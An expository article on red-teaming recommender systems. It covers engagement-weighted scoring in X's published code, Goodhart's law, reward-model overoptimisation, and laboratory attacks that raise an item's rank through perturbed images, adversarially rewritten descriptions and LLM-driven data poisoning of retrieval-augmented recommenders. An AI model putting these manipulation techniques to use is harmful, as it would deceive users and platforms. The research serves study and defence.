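# Red-teaming recommender systems: searching for content that scores highly and causes harm

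## What a recommender rewards and how a red team tests it

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a service sees. Recommenders fill the feeds of social networks, the queue of next videos on streaming sites and the product rows of online shops. These services have far too many items for a person to look through. In most large recommenders, a machine-learning model uses users' past behavior to estimate how likely a given user is to click on an item, watch it, like it or reply to it. The recommender then puts the items with the highest estimates first.

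Engineers call these recorded actions engagement. *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, defined engagement as ordinary user behaviour that people believe to correlate with value to the user, the platform or some other party. The correlation is loose, since people also reply to posts that insult them and sit through videos that upset them. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for that value.

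A red team is a group of people, or a program, that searches for a system's failures. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. In a recommender, the red team looks for items that score highly and harm the people who see them. Platforms rarely publish their scores, and harm is hard to measure from outside, so few published studies have data on both. Most of the evidence is partial and comes from laboratory attacks on models, public contests, accounts set up for invented users on live services, and experiments on real people's feeds.

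### How a feed comes together

X (formerly Twitter) is the best-documented example because the company has published much of the code behind its default feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) covers the September 2025 version of that code, roughly 615,000 lines, and traces each decision from the finished feed back to the component that made it.

When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests supply the rest. The system drops duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen. It fetches facts about the author, the user and the post from other services. A ranking model then scores each remaining post for that user. Further filters can remove posts with labels such as spam or gore, and a last stage mixes in advertisements and suggestions of accounts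 to follow.

X published a rewritten system in January 2026 and kept this broad order. According to the documentation of the new code (X, 2026), the ranking model scores each candidate using the user's history but not the other candidates. This helps a tester because a post's predicted engagement does not depend on which posts it competes with. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces the code that X released in August 2026 and reports that the system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The system keeps extra posts because it checks whether a post may appear at all after ranking, and some of the 50 fail.

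The order of operations matters to a red team because a harmful post reaches nobody, however high its score, if the gathering stage misses it or a late filter removes it. The post at the top of a feed may not have the best prediction behind it, since fixed multipliers change the score before the final sort. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 code, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score by default, and a reply from such an account keeps 56.25%. In the code of August 2026, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% and the third keeps 43.75%. Anyone who looks only at the finished feed cannot easily tell these effects apart.

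### The score as a weighted sum

Write R(u, x) for the score of item x for user u. The usual form is

R(u, x) = Σ w_k · p_k(u, x)

where k runs over the kinds of action that the platform records, p_k(u, x) is the model's estimate of the probability that u will take action k on seeing x, and w_k is the weight that the platform gives to that action. The result is the learned reward: a score, estimated from past user behaviour, that engineers build or train the recommender to maximise.

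*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes probabilities from weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which an engineer can check against what users later do. The weights are the company's judgement of what each action is worth, and no amount of click data can show that judgement to be right.

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a full watch at 2. It ranks two clips for the same viewer. One shows how to stop a leaking tap, and the other insults the people of the viewer's home town. The table shows the predicted probability of each action and how much it adds to each clip's score.

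| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Full watch (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful clip | 0.10, adds 0.10 | 0.01, adds 0.10 | 0.30, adds 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Insulting clip | 0.04, adds 0.04 | 0.06, adds 0.60 | 0.25, adds 0.50 | 1.14 |

The viewer is less likely to like or finish the insulting clip than the one about the leaking tap. The insulting clip still ranks first because its 6% chance of a reply adds 0.60 to its score, and an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. If only the reply weight were lowered to 3.2, the two clips would tie, and below 3.2 the leaking tap clip would rank first.

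Li and Gao call this property of the sum engagement fungibility. A strong forecast of one action can make up for a weak forecast of another, and the weights determine by how much. They worry that likes and reposts, which take one click, make up for missing replies, which they consider more thoughtful. In the invented example, replies instead make up for missing likes and reposts, and the replies are the problem. It is doubtful that any single action reliably indicates thought.

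Weights can also be negative. X subtracts for the predicted chance that the viewer will block or mute the author or report the post. If the model gave the insulting clip a 0.2% chance of a report and the helpful clip none, the platform would need a report weight of about −170 to bring the two level. Real weights can be that large. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's code of August 2026 gives a like 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect. A predicted chance of 1 in 10,000 that this viewer will report the post subtracts 0.023 from its score, about as much as a 5% chance of a like adds.

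A score is also a poor guide to exposure, meaning how often users see an item. The ranking code that Twitter first released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. He explained that users react to what they see and the system learns from their reactions, so the eventual gain could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. A red team that raises R has shown that an item gains in the ranking, but still needs to measure how many more people see it.

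### The search problem

A red team working on a recommender faces a search with a constraint. Let H(u, x) be a harm measure, a judgement of how badly item x harms user u, and let h be the level that counts as a failure. The task is to

find the x that maximises R(u, x), subject to H(u, x) ≥ h

where x ranges over the items that the gathering stage could pick up and the filters would let through. If human raters score harm from 0 to 10 and h is 6, the leaking tap drops out at once, and the insulting clip competes with whatever else the raters placed at 6 or above. A team can also turn the problem round: fix the score that an item needs to get into the feed, and look for the most harmful item that reaches it.

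Red teaming a chatbot is simpler than red teaming a recommender. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a target model, an attacker that writes prompts for it and a separate judge that classifies the reply as safe or unsafe. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) formulates the task as a search for the prompt that maximises a harm score. Harm can be the whole objective because a chatbot fails whenever it produces a dangerous reply. But a social network's catalogue already contains insults and false cures, so finding one proves nothing about the recommender. The recommender fails when it gives harmful content a high score, so the search has to measure both the content's harm and the recommender's score.

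The score of 1.14 also means little by itself. It needs to be compared with the score of a harmless clip on the same subject, or with the lowest score that gets into the feed. If the last of the 35 places goes to a post with 0.90, the viewer sees the insult but not the tap.

Beutel and colleagues also ask for many different failures rather than the same one repeatedly. This applies to recommenders too, because items reach high scores for different reasons. Sometimes the forecast is wrong, as when someone doctors a product photograph and the model predicts clicks that no shopper would make. The forecast can also be right, as when people do reply to an insult and the weights raise its score for those replies. A more accurate model would lower the photograph's score but not the insult's. Both kinds of item tend to collect at the top of the ranking, since the harder a system selects on a proxy,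 the more its picks depend on what the proxy gets wrong.

### Why harm needs its own measure

H must be defined independently of R. If a platform defined harm as a high predicted chance that users will report an item, items with a high H would tend to have a low R, because R already includes that prediction with a large negative weight. The platform would then find few failures even if its feed was harming people. For example, a false cure that readers welcome and pass on to their relatives would not count as harmful. Treating heavy engagement as evidence of harm is the opposite mistake, because it makes every top-ranked item a failure by definition.

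The same caution applies inside the search. Ziakas and colleagues keep the classifier that guides their attacker separate from the measures that grade the results, because using the same classifier for both would inflate the success rate. An attacker optimized heavily against a single classifier will find cases that the classifier mislabels along with real failures. A red team that uses software to find items with H above h should therefore have human raters, or at least a different classifier, check the results.

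Engagement logs alone do not provide a separate measure of harm. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that systems that try to balance engagement against a second aim need supplementary data on that aim. The paper considers the harm of unwanted exposure to sensitive content. H depends on the user as well as the item because users differ in what exposure is unwanted. For example, a video about dieting may have no effect on most viewers but harm someone with an eating disorder.

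In practice H comes from human raters, a classifier or a written policy, and each can miss what matters. Li and Gao rate posts by the credibility of the websites they link to, because nobody has yet established whether a fresh claim is true when the recommender has to rank it. This measure is usable, but a true story from a website with low credibility will get a low rating. Labels that a platform applies to its own content are harder to interpret. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code receives labels such as "slop", "spam" and "low quality" from the company's language model, Grok, and that the release doesn't define them.

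A company can game a measure applied to it even when the measure is independent of R. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) examines a platform that knows in advance how an auditor will score it. The platform can improve its score by changing what it measures, how it labels content, or which of several equivalent versions of a post it shows, without reducing how much harmful material users see. For example, if the auditor's classifier catches one wording of a message that encourages self-harm but misses a paraphrase, the platform can show the paraphrase. The paper's remedy for this substitution is to give every version in a group of equivalents the group's worst score.

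### What a red team can vary

A tester varies the item in the formula above by writing a post, editing an image or rewording a title. The tester holds the user and the recommender fixed and looks for versions that score higher and remain harmful.

A tester can instead leave the items alone and vary the user's behaviour. X's ranking model and the model that finds candidates from strangers both take the user's engagement history as input, so an account's likes, replies and viewing change both the pool of posts and the predictions for each one. If a few angry replies raise the predicted chance of a reply to the insulting clip from 0.06 to 0.12, the clip's score rises from 1.14 to 1.74. Researchers study this with test accounts, which belong to invented users and are run by people or software to record what the service recommends. The tester then searches for a history of behaviour that leads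 to harmful recommendations, ideally one that an ordinary person might have.

A researcher can also vary the recommender itself. A trained system chooses its next item by a rule called a policy, and reinforcement learning changes that policy step by step, through trial and error, to increase a reward. The researcher can make engagement the reward, train the system, and then apply the harm measure, H, to whatever it shows. Nobody has to think up a harmful item beforehand. Training may settle on a sequence that no human tester would have tried, in which each item is mild but the sequence as a whole is harmful. Scoring items one at a time would miss this, so H has to cover whole sequences as well.

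### How much the tester can see

The terms for a tester's level of access come from research on chatbots. A tester with full access, called white-box access, knows the model's design, its internal parameters and how its developers trained it. The tester can then compute the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the item raises R fastest, and change the item in that direction. This works most directly on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Words cannot change so gradually, and Beutel and colleagues note that attacks of this type on text often produce strings that no person would write.

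A tester who sees only scores can submit many versions, keep the best, alter it and submit again. This takes more attempts, but the tester doesn't need to know how the model works inside and still knows what R is. With black-box access, the tester sees no scores, only the output, which for a feed is the items and their order. One feed shows at best that one post ranked above another, and that order also reflects multipliers, filters and advertisements. On a live platform, experiments on items also mean showing harmful posts to real people. Pattrn raises a related objection to test accounts, which may draw real users into dealings with people who do not exist.

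Published code is hard to place on this scale. Bekavac and Mayer sort the parts of X's 2025 system by how far an outsider can inspect them. The release includes both the logic and the numbers for some parts, such as the 48-hour limit. For others, it includes the logic but not the working values. All 30 ranking weights, for example, are zero in the release because X sets the real ones elsewhere. For the ranking models, the code shows only that it calls another service and gets back a prediction. A few parts, such as the list of posts that X treats as "evergreen", appear only as names. According to Narayanan's essay, a model's behavior generally depends more on the data it learns from than on the learning method, so code without data or a trained model leaves out most of what determines a ranking.

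X has since given outsiders much more access to scores. In August 2026 it published its weights, and its head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker and the score themselves (quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so as not to help people evade them. An outside red team can therefore calculate R for a post but can't be sure whether the post would get past the filters. It also has to trust that X runs the code it published.

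### Finding a failure and counting failures

A red team can show that a failure exists by finding one harmful item with a top score. An audit measures how a system behaves, most often how common a problem is, so the auditor needs a sample that resembles what users see. One widely known measure is the violative view rate, which Pattrn defines as the estimated percentage of views on a platform that go to content that violates the platform's own policies. The rate excludes harmful content that those policies permit.

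A red team's success rate and a random audit's harm rate can't be converted into each other. Suppose a red team tries 10,000 items and finds 50 that combine a high score with serious harm. That 0.5% doesn't estimate how often users see such items, because the team chose items it thought likely to succeed. Now suppose an auditor draws 1,000 views at random and finds nothing harmful. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, but on a service with a billion views a day, that could still be almost three million harmful views. Beutel and colleagues give finding rare failures as a main use of automated red teaming, and this example supports them, because a random sample of practical size will usually miss such failures.

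Neither result is enough to identify a cause. Pattrn distinguishes experiments, which change one part of the recommender and compare the outcomes, from observation, in which researchers record what users see, and self-report, in which users describe what they see. Only experiments can show that a particular design choice caused a difference in exposure.

Researchers use "audit" for many kinds of work, and Bekavac and Mayer's code audit estimates no rate at all, so three questions about a study are more useful than its label. The first is whether the researchers could see the reward. If they couldn't, a harmful item may rank high because of a multiplier or the gathering stage, and they can only infer that the learned reward is responsible. The second is whether they measured harm separately from the score. An attack that moves a harmless product from page nine to page one proves that someone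 can manipulate the score, but doesn't show whether the score favours harmful items. The third is whether they searched for the failure on purpose. A failure in an ordinary sample is worrying because nobody was looking for it, while finding no failure is much more reassuring after a determined search than after a casual look.

Li and Gao's study has two of the three, a score and a harm measure. They rebuilt X's 2023 scoring and used it to score every post in a collection from the 2024 American election, with the credibility of linked websites as a rough measure of harm. They compared scoring rules across the whole collection, which suits a question about averages, but did not search for the worst post that the score would promote.

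## Why a search for high scores can find harmful content

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Engagement may track value to the user quite well across an ordinary sample of posts but still be a poor indicator of the value of the 50 posts with the highest predicted engagement.

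*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces such failures to four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the most basic, called regressional, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, even if nobody acts in bad faith or makes a mistake.

### A score with two ingredients

Suppose that an item's score R is the sum of V, its value to the user, and G, the pull of attention-getting tricks such as a misleading title or a taunt:

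R = V + G

Across the catalogue, V and G are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. V has variance 1 and G has variance s. We assume the average item neither helps nor harms anyone, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

For normal variables, the expected V at a given score is a straight line through zero, with slope Cov(V, R) / Var(R). The covariance is 1, because G is independent of V, and the variance of R is 1 + s. So

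E[V | R = r] = r / (1 + s)

and the rest of the score, rs / (1 + s), is the expected amount of tricks. Now let tricks do harm, and write the true benefit as V − cG, where c is the harm from one unit of tricks. Then

E[V − cG | R = r] = r(1 − cs) / (1 + s)

When cs exceeds 1, this is negative for every score above zero, and the higher the score, the worse the expected result.

Suppose an item has a score of 4 and c is 0.5. If s is 1, the expected split is 2 units of value and 2 of tricks, so the expected benefit is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If s is 3, the expected split is 1 unit of value and 3 of tricks, so the expected benefit is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Each unit of tricks does the same harm in both cases, but tricks vary more when s is 3, so they account for more of any high score.

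These are averages, and a red team cares about the spread around them. The variance of the benefit at a given score is (1 + c)² s / (1 + s). About 17% of the items that score 4 do more harm than good when s = 1, and about 65% do when s = 3. A ranking can therefore help users on average and still put many harmful items near the top.

In this simple model, expected benefit either rises or falls with the score across the whole range of scores. If cs exceeded 1, a platform could discover it by asking users about a random sample of posts, because the higher-scoring posts in the sample would tend to benefit them less. It is harder to detect a score that tracks benefit for ordinary posts and stops doing so only at the highest scores. Modeling such a score requires a different distribution or a link between V and G.

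### Heavy tails and linked traits

Values many standard deviations from the mean almost never occur in a normal distribution, but they are rare rather than negligible in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of personal wealth. If a few tricks raise scores far more than the rest, an extremely high score most likely comes from one of them.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error in a score is heavy-tailed, and value is independent of the error and has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected value of items above a threshold falls back to the catalogue average as the threshold rises. In the notation above, the expected V tends to zero, tricks make up nearly the whole score, and the expected benefit of an item scoring r approaches −cr. The condition that cs exceed 1 is no longer needed, because any positive c makes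 the expected benefit negative once the score is high enough.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that a high score can also become an excellent guide to value, when value has a heavier tail than the error. When value is bounded and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, expected value first rises with stricter selection and then drops. For power-law errors, the paper derives a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the strictest safe selection is the top 49%. Keeping only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. X's ranker is roughly this selective, keeping 50 posts out of a few thousand.

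Strictly speaking, a recommender's score can't have a heavy tail, because a weighted sum of probabilities never exceeds the sum of its positive weights. But if a typical post has a 1% chance of a reply and a rare one has a 50% chance, the tail may behave like a heavy one over the range that matters.

V and G may also be linked. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to a goal and an error that covary. With covariance k between V and G, the expected value at score r becomes r(1 + k) / (1 + s + 2k), and the expected benefit becomes

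r(1 + k − c(s + k)) / (1 + s + 2k)

In the harmful example, with r = 4, c = 0.5 and s = 3, a covariance of 1 raises the expected benefit from −0.5 to 0. A covariance of −1, meaning that worse items tend to use more tricks, lowers it to −2.

Dependence between the error and the goal can do much more damage when the error has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As selection on the score gets stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a 2025 paper on the limits of AI optimisation, reserves the term "catastrophic" for this outcome.

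### When creators choose their tricks

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed catalogue. On a real platform, people make items in order to have them recommended, so V and G depend on what the ranking rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure adversarial when people exploit the measure for their own goals.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse this as a game. Each of two or more creators makes one item and chooses its quality q and its amount of tricks g. In their main example,

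engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg, with γ at least 0 and below 1

benefit to the user = q − g/t + a

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, so 1/t replaces c, and a is the benefit of an item on which nobody has spent any effort. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement among those whose benefit is not negative, and that item's creator earns 1.

Tricks raise engagement as much as quality does and cost less, so a creator adds tricks first. Once the user's benefit falls to zero, each further unit of tricks needs 1/t units of quality to keep the user from leaving. With t = 2 and a = 1, an item with 4 units of tricks needs 1 unit of quality, and an item with 6 needs 2. No creator can safely settle on one combination, because a rival could slightly outscore it. At equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, creators pick at random from a range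 of combinations, and combinations with more tricks have at least as much quality as those with fewer. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all share one tolerance, provided that tricks cost something. When tolerances differ, the pattern holds among the items aimed at each group but not necessarily across the whole catalogue.

They also find, more surprisingly, that making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what users consume. A creator gains only 1 from being shown, which limits what the creator will spend, and costlier tricks leave less of that budget for quality. The table gives the equilibrium averages for two creators when t and a are both 1.

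| Ranking rule | Cost of tricks (γ) | Average quality consumed | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Raising the cost of tricks from 0 to 0.5 cuts quality by about four fifths, yet users end up slightly better off because some creators now stop before tricks cancel the whole benefit. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform that publishes its ranking rule makes tricks easier to find, which lowers their cost and so may improve the quality people consume. In this example, lowering the cost back to 0 would leave users with no benefit.

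Random choice beats engagement ranking here because it gives creators no reason to add tricks. They make the item without them, and the user keeps its full benefit of 1. The platform still leaves out every item that would make the user worse off. When all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking is strictly worse than random choice if a is positive, and both give users zero benefit if a is zero or negative. In a related example about watch time with two groups of users, engagement ranking can do better when the groups have similar tolerances, and random choice can do better when their tolerances are far apart.

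In this game, the platform knows each user's tolerance, and users can tell in advance whether an item is worth their time, so nobody consumes anything with a negative benefit. Tricks can use up everything a user would have gained, but they cannot cause the net harm that appears when cs exceeds 1. The game therefore doesn't cover a person who believes a false cure or cannot stop watching. Other models leave out tricks altogether. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) sets users' utility equal to the quality of what they see and uses engagement as a proxy for their welfare, so high engagement cannot be bad for anyone in its model.

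Immorlica and colleagues checked the link between quality and tricks using survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the reader rated the author as seeming, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. Among political tweets it was 0.092 and 0.138 respectively. Among other tweets it was 0.048 and 0.004, the last statistically indistinguishable from zero.

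The signs fit the theory but support it only weakly. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may mean only that angry tweets attract likes. In the personalised feed, the correlation is higher across all tweets than within either political tweets or other tweets, which suggests that part of it comes from differences between the two groups. The researchers did not see Twitter's scores, had no separate measure of harm and did not search for bad cases.

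### The curve of over-optimisation

The best measurements of how a learned reward behaves under heavy optimisation come from language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to raise the predicted score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised for the small models' scores and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

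They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true score T followed

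T = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

T = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both cases the true score rises, peaks and then falls while the small model's score keeps climbing. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best answer of about 150 would give the highest true score, and it would take the best of about 24 million to undo the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

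The normal-distribution model cannot explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage, r/(1 + s) in the notation above, and note that it implies a true score that always rises with the learned one. They attribute the fall mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation moves the answers away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their true scores took longer to fall.

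*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula for this curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so the problem persists without one. A common safeguard is to limit how far the trained model can diverge from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed error, some strategies earn an arbitrarily high reward within that limit while being no more useful than the starting model. The two public reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but others may not be.

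Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also account for the amount of training data. In their theory, the achievable true gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the predicted effect of data with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains for their smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish fast under both. If every comparison bears on every request, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises their theoretical ceiling by less than 40%.

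### What carries over to recommenders

A ranker that picks the top post from 1,700 candidates is doing best-of-n selection with n = 1,700, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues measured. A red team that writes thousands of versions of each post adds more selection pressure and reaches regions of the scoring function that the current catalogue may not cover. Creators who test titles and thumbnails can reach the same regions later. The extremal mechanism also applies, since a model trained on clicks from ordinary posts has little data about very unusual ones.

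The α and β of a language model's reward can't be used to predict when pushing a feed's score higher would start to make the content worse. The limit on divergence has no obvious counterpart either, because a platform can't keep its creators close to the posts they used to write. Gao and colleagues expected their experiments to miss deliberate manipulation of the reward because they thought their models were too weak to attempt it, but creators can attempt it.

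The largest difference is that the small reward model in these experiments learns from labels that are correct by definition, so more data brings it closer to the goal. A recommender has no such labels, and as with the insulting clip, predicting replies more accurately need not make its score a better measure of benefit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out a related gap, between what labellers choose and what people want.

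Recommenders also change the people whose behaviour they predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a toy simulation in which past recommendations pull a user's stated preferences towards what the system has already shown. The designer's measure underestimates that pull. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the designer's actual goal. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest score any version reached on the goal was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as suggestive because they chose how much the measure underestimates the pull. Later sections cover experiments that train recommenders against a learned reward and measure the gap instead of assuming it.

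### The size of c and s

No theorem can determine how large c and s are on a real platform. X's published weights help with estimating R, but they don't show how much of R comes from value and how much from tricks.

Asking users how much each post benefited them, and plotting their answers against the scores, would help up to a point. In the simple model, the slope of the resulting line estimates (1 − cs) / (1 + s). A slope of −0.125 would show that high scores go with harm. But tricks might vary a great deal and each do modest damage (s = 3, c = 0.5), or vary less and each do more (s = 1, c = 1.25), and both cases would produce this slope. Separating them takes a further measurement, such as how widely the reported benefits vary. The answer would also differ between users, and s would change as creators learned which tricks the ranking rewards.

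## Laboratory attacks that change an item to raise its rank

A seller who wants a product to rank higher can improve the product or change its listing. Computer scientists have tested how much changing only the listing can raise a product's rank. In the model R = V + G, the attacker edits the picture or description to increase G, while the value V stays fixed because the product does not change. Some edits, such as a boastful title, might also attract shoppers, while others are invisible to people and affect only the recommender's forecast.

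### Altering the picture

Sellers commonly supply the product photographs in online shops. A recommender that uses these photographs often passes each one through a publicly available image-recognition model, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. A private part of the recommender then combines the features with the user's history to produce a score. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) used the public image-recognition model to attack the private part of the recommender.

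Their attacker needs to know how the score responds to each pixel. By the chain rule of calculus,

∂score/∂pixels = ∂score/∂features × ∂features/∂pixels

Anyone can compute the last factor, because the image model is public. The attacker estimates the other factor by uploading slightly altered copies of the photograph and comparing their scores. The attacker then changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process. Working with 2,048 features instead of every pixel keeps the number of uploads down to 640, with 32 copies in each of 20 rounds. Cohen and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because further changes left visible noise on white backgrounds. If a shop shows no scores, the attacker uses 1 − r/N as the score of an item ranked r among N.

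The experiment used two image-aware recommenders, VBPR and DeepStyle, trained on Amazon data, and 100 random pairs of a user and a product. The attacker knew what each user had bought and could open an account with the same history. With VBPR and a catalogue of 455,412 clothing items, the product reached the user's top 20 in 91% of cases when the attacker had full access to the model. The figure was 58% when the attacker saw scores, 53% with the full ranking and 23% with only the top 1% of the ranking. Without an attack, a random product almost never reaches the top 20. In electronics, however, the attack did better with the top 1% of the ranking (50%) than with all of it (27%), so it is uncertain how much limited access weakens the attack.

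Promoting an item to all users is much harder than promoting it to one known user, because a change that raises the score for some users lowers it for others. When the attacker targeted all users and saw only the top 1% of the ranking, the product entered the top 20 for about 1.6% of users. A cruder method, replacing a product's photograph with that of the most popular item in its category, raised products by thousands of places on average but almost never into the top 20, so a large gain in rank can bring no exposure.

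### Rewriting the description

Text needs a different method, since words cannot shift by tiny amounts and a description full of superlatives looks like spam. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained small language models to rewrite descriptions with both problems in mind. Their method, ATR, minimises the sum of two penalties:

L = L_text + λ Σ max(M_u − R(u, x) + m, 0)

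L_text is large when the model predicts the wording of real product descriptions poorly, so reducing it keeps the text fluent. The second penalty compares the item's score R(u, x) with M_u, the highest score that any item gets for user u. It falls to zero once the item exceeds that score by a small margin m, so training stops raising the score of an item that already ranks first. The sum runs over a sample of users and target items, and λ sets the balance between fluency and rank.

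The model trained first on L_text alone, to learn the style of the catalogue, and then on the combined objective. On Amazon book data with a recommender called HybridMF, the target books had an average rank of 542.5 with their original descriptions. Rewrites from a model that had completed only the first stage gave 550.5, slightly worse than no attack. The combined objective alone gave 398.0, and both stages together gave 366.0. With both stages, the targets' average predicted rating rose only from 4.26 to 4.40, but this lifted them an average of 176 places.

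The same gap explains why larger general-purpose models did worse. GPT-4, asked to rewrite the descriptions without any ranking objective, pushed the books down to an average rank of 579.4, and Llama 2 pushed them down to 635.3. A fluent rewrite may add or remove wording that raises an item's rank, and these models weren't trained to add it. GPT-4 did sometimes help. On Amazon electronics it improved the average rank from 871.6 to 760.8, but ATR improved it to 539.9. When Oh and colleagues gave Llama 2 a few of ATR's rewrites as examples, its result on the books improved from 635.3 to 536.1.

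An outside seller cannot compute R(u, x) directly. For that case, the researchers queried the recommender with up to 5,000 fake users and trained a stand-in model on its outputs. Rewrites that scored well on the stand-in brought the average rank in the real recommender to 385.0. This was nearly as good as with full access, but the attacker had to know the general type of recommender in advance.

Five people also each looked at 20 sets of three descriptions and picked the most realistic one in each set. They picked ATR's version 32 times and the version by GPT-2, an older model, 9 times, so they presumably picked the original in most of the 100 comparisons. ATR's text is plausible, but calling it indistinguishable from the original is an overstatement.

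### Recommenders built on language models

In newer systems, a language model reads the items' text, and sometimes their pictures, and chooses or orders the items, so a seller's words go directly into the ranking model.

*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025) tested recommenders that retrieve films with suitable descriptions and then have a language model rank them. The films came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Without feedback from the recommender, a language model changed about 10% of the words in the descriptions of unpopular films, adding emotional language, phrases borrowed from popular films, or both. In the version built on OpenAI's models, adding both improved the average final rank from 7.00 to 4.67.

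The full results are much less consistent. Eight of nine promotion tests moved the films up on the OpenAI version, but only one of nine did on a version that used Sentence Transformer, an open-source text encoder. That test's average rank of exactly 1.00 suggests that very few target films made the list. Nazary and colleagues also tried to push popular films down. The films moved up in 16 of 18 tests and down by less than a fifth of a place in the other two, although the researchers concluded that the attack worked. Sellers seldom control their rivals' descriptions, so they would need some other method to push rivals down, such as coordinated false reporting.

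Guan, Hao and colleagues (*C3H*, 2026) also worked without feedback but planned their edits more carefully. Their main target was VIP5, a recommender that compresses each picture into a few units before comparing items. They reasoned that a feature would carry extra weight if it survived compression and appeared in both the text and the picture. The attacker uses public image and text models to rate each phrase for both properties, multiplies the two ratings, and makes the highest-scoring phrases more prominent. The edits only delete or reorder words, crop the picture, or adjust its brightness and contrast.

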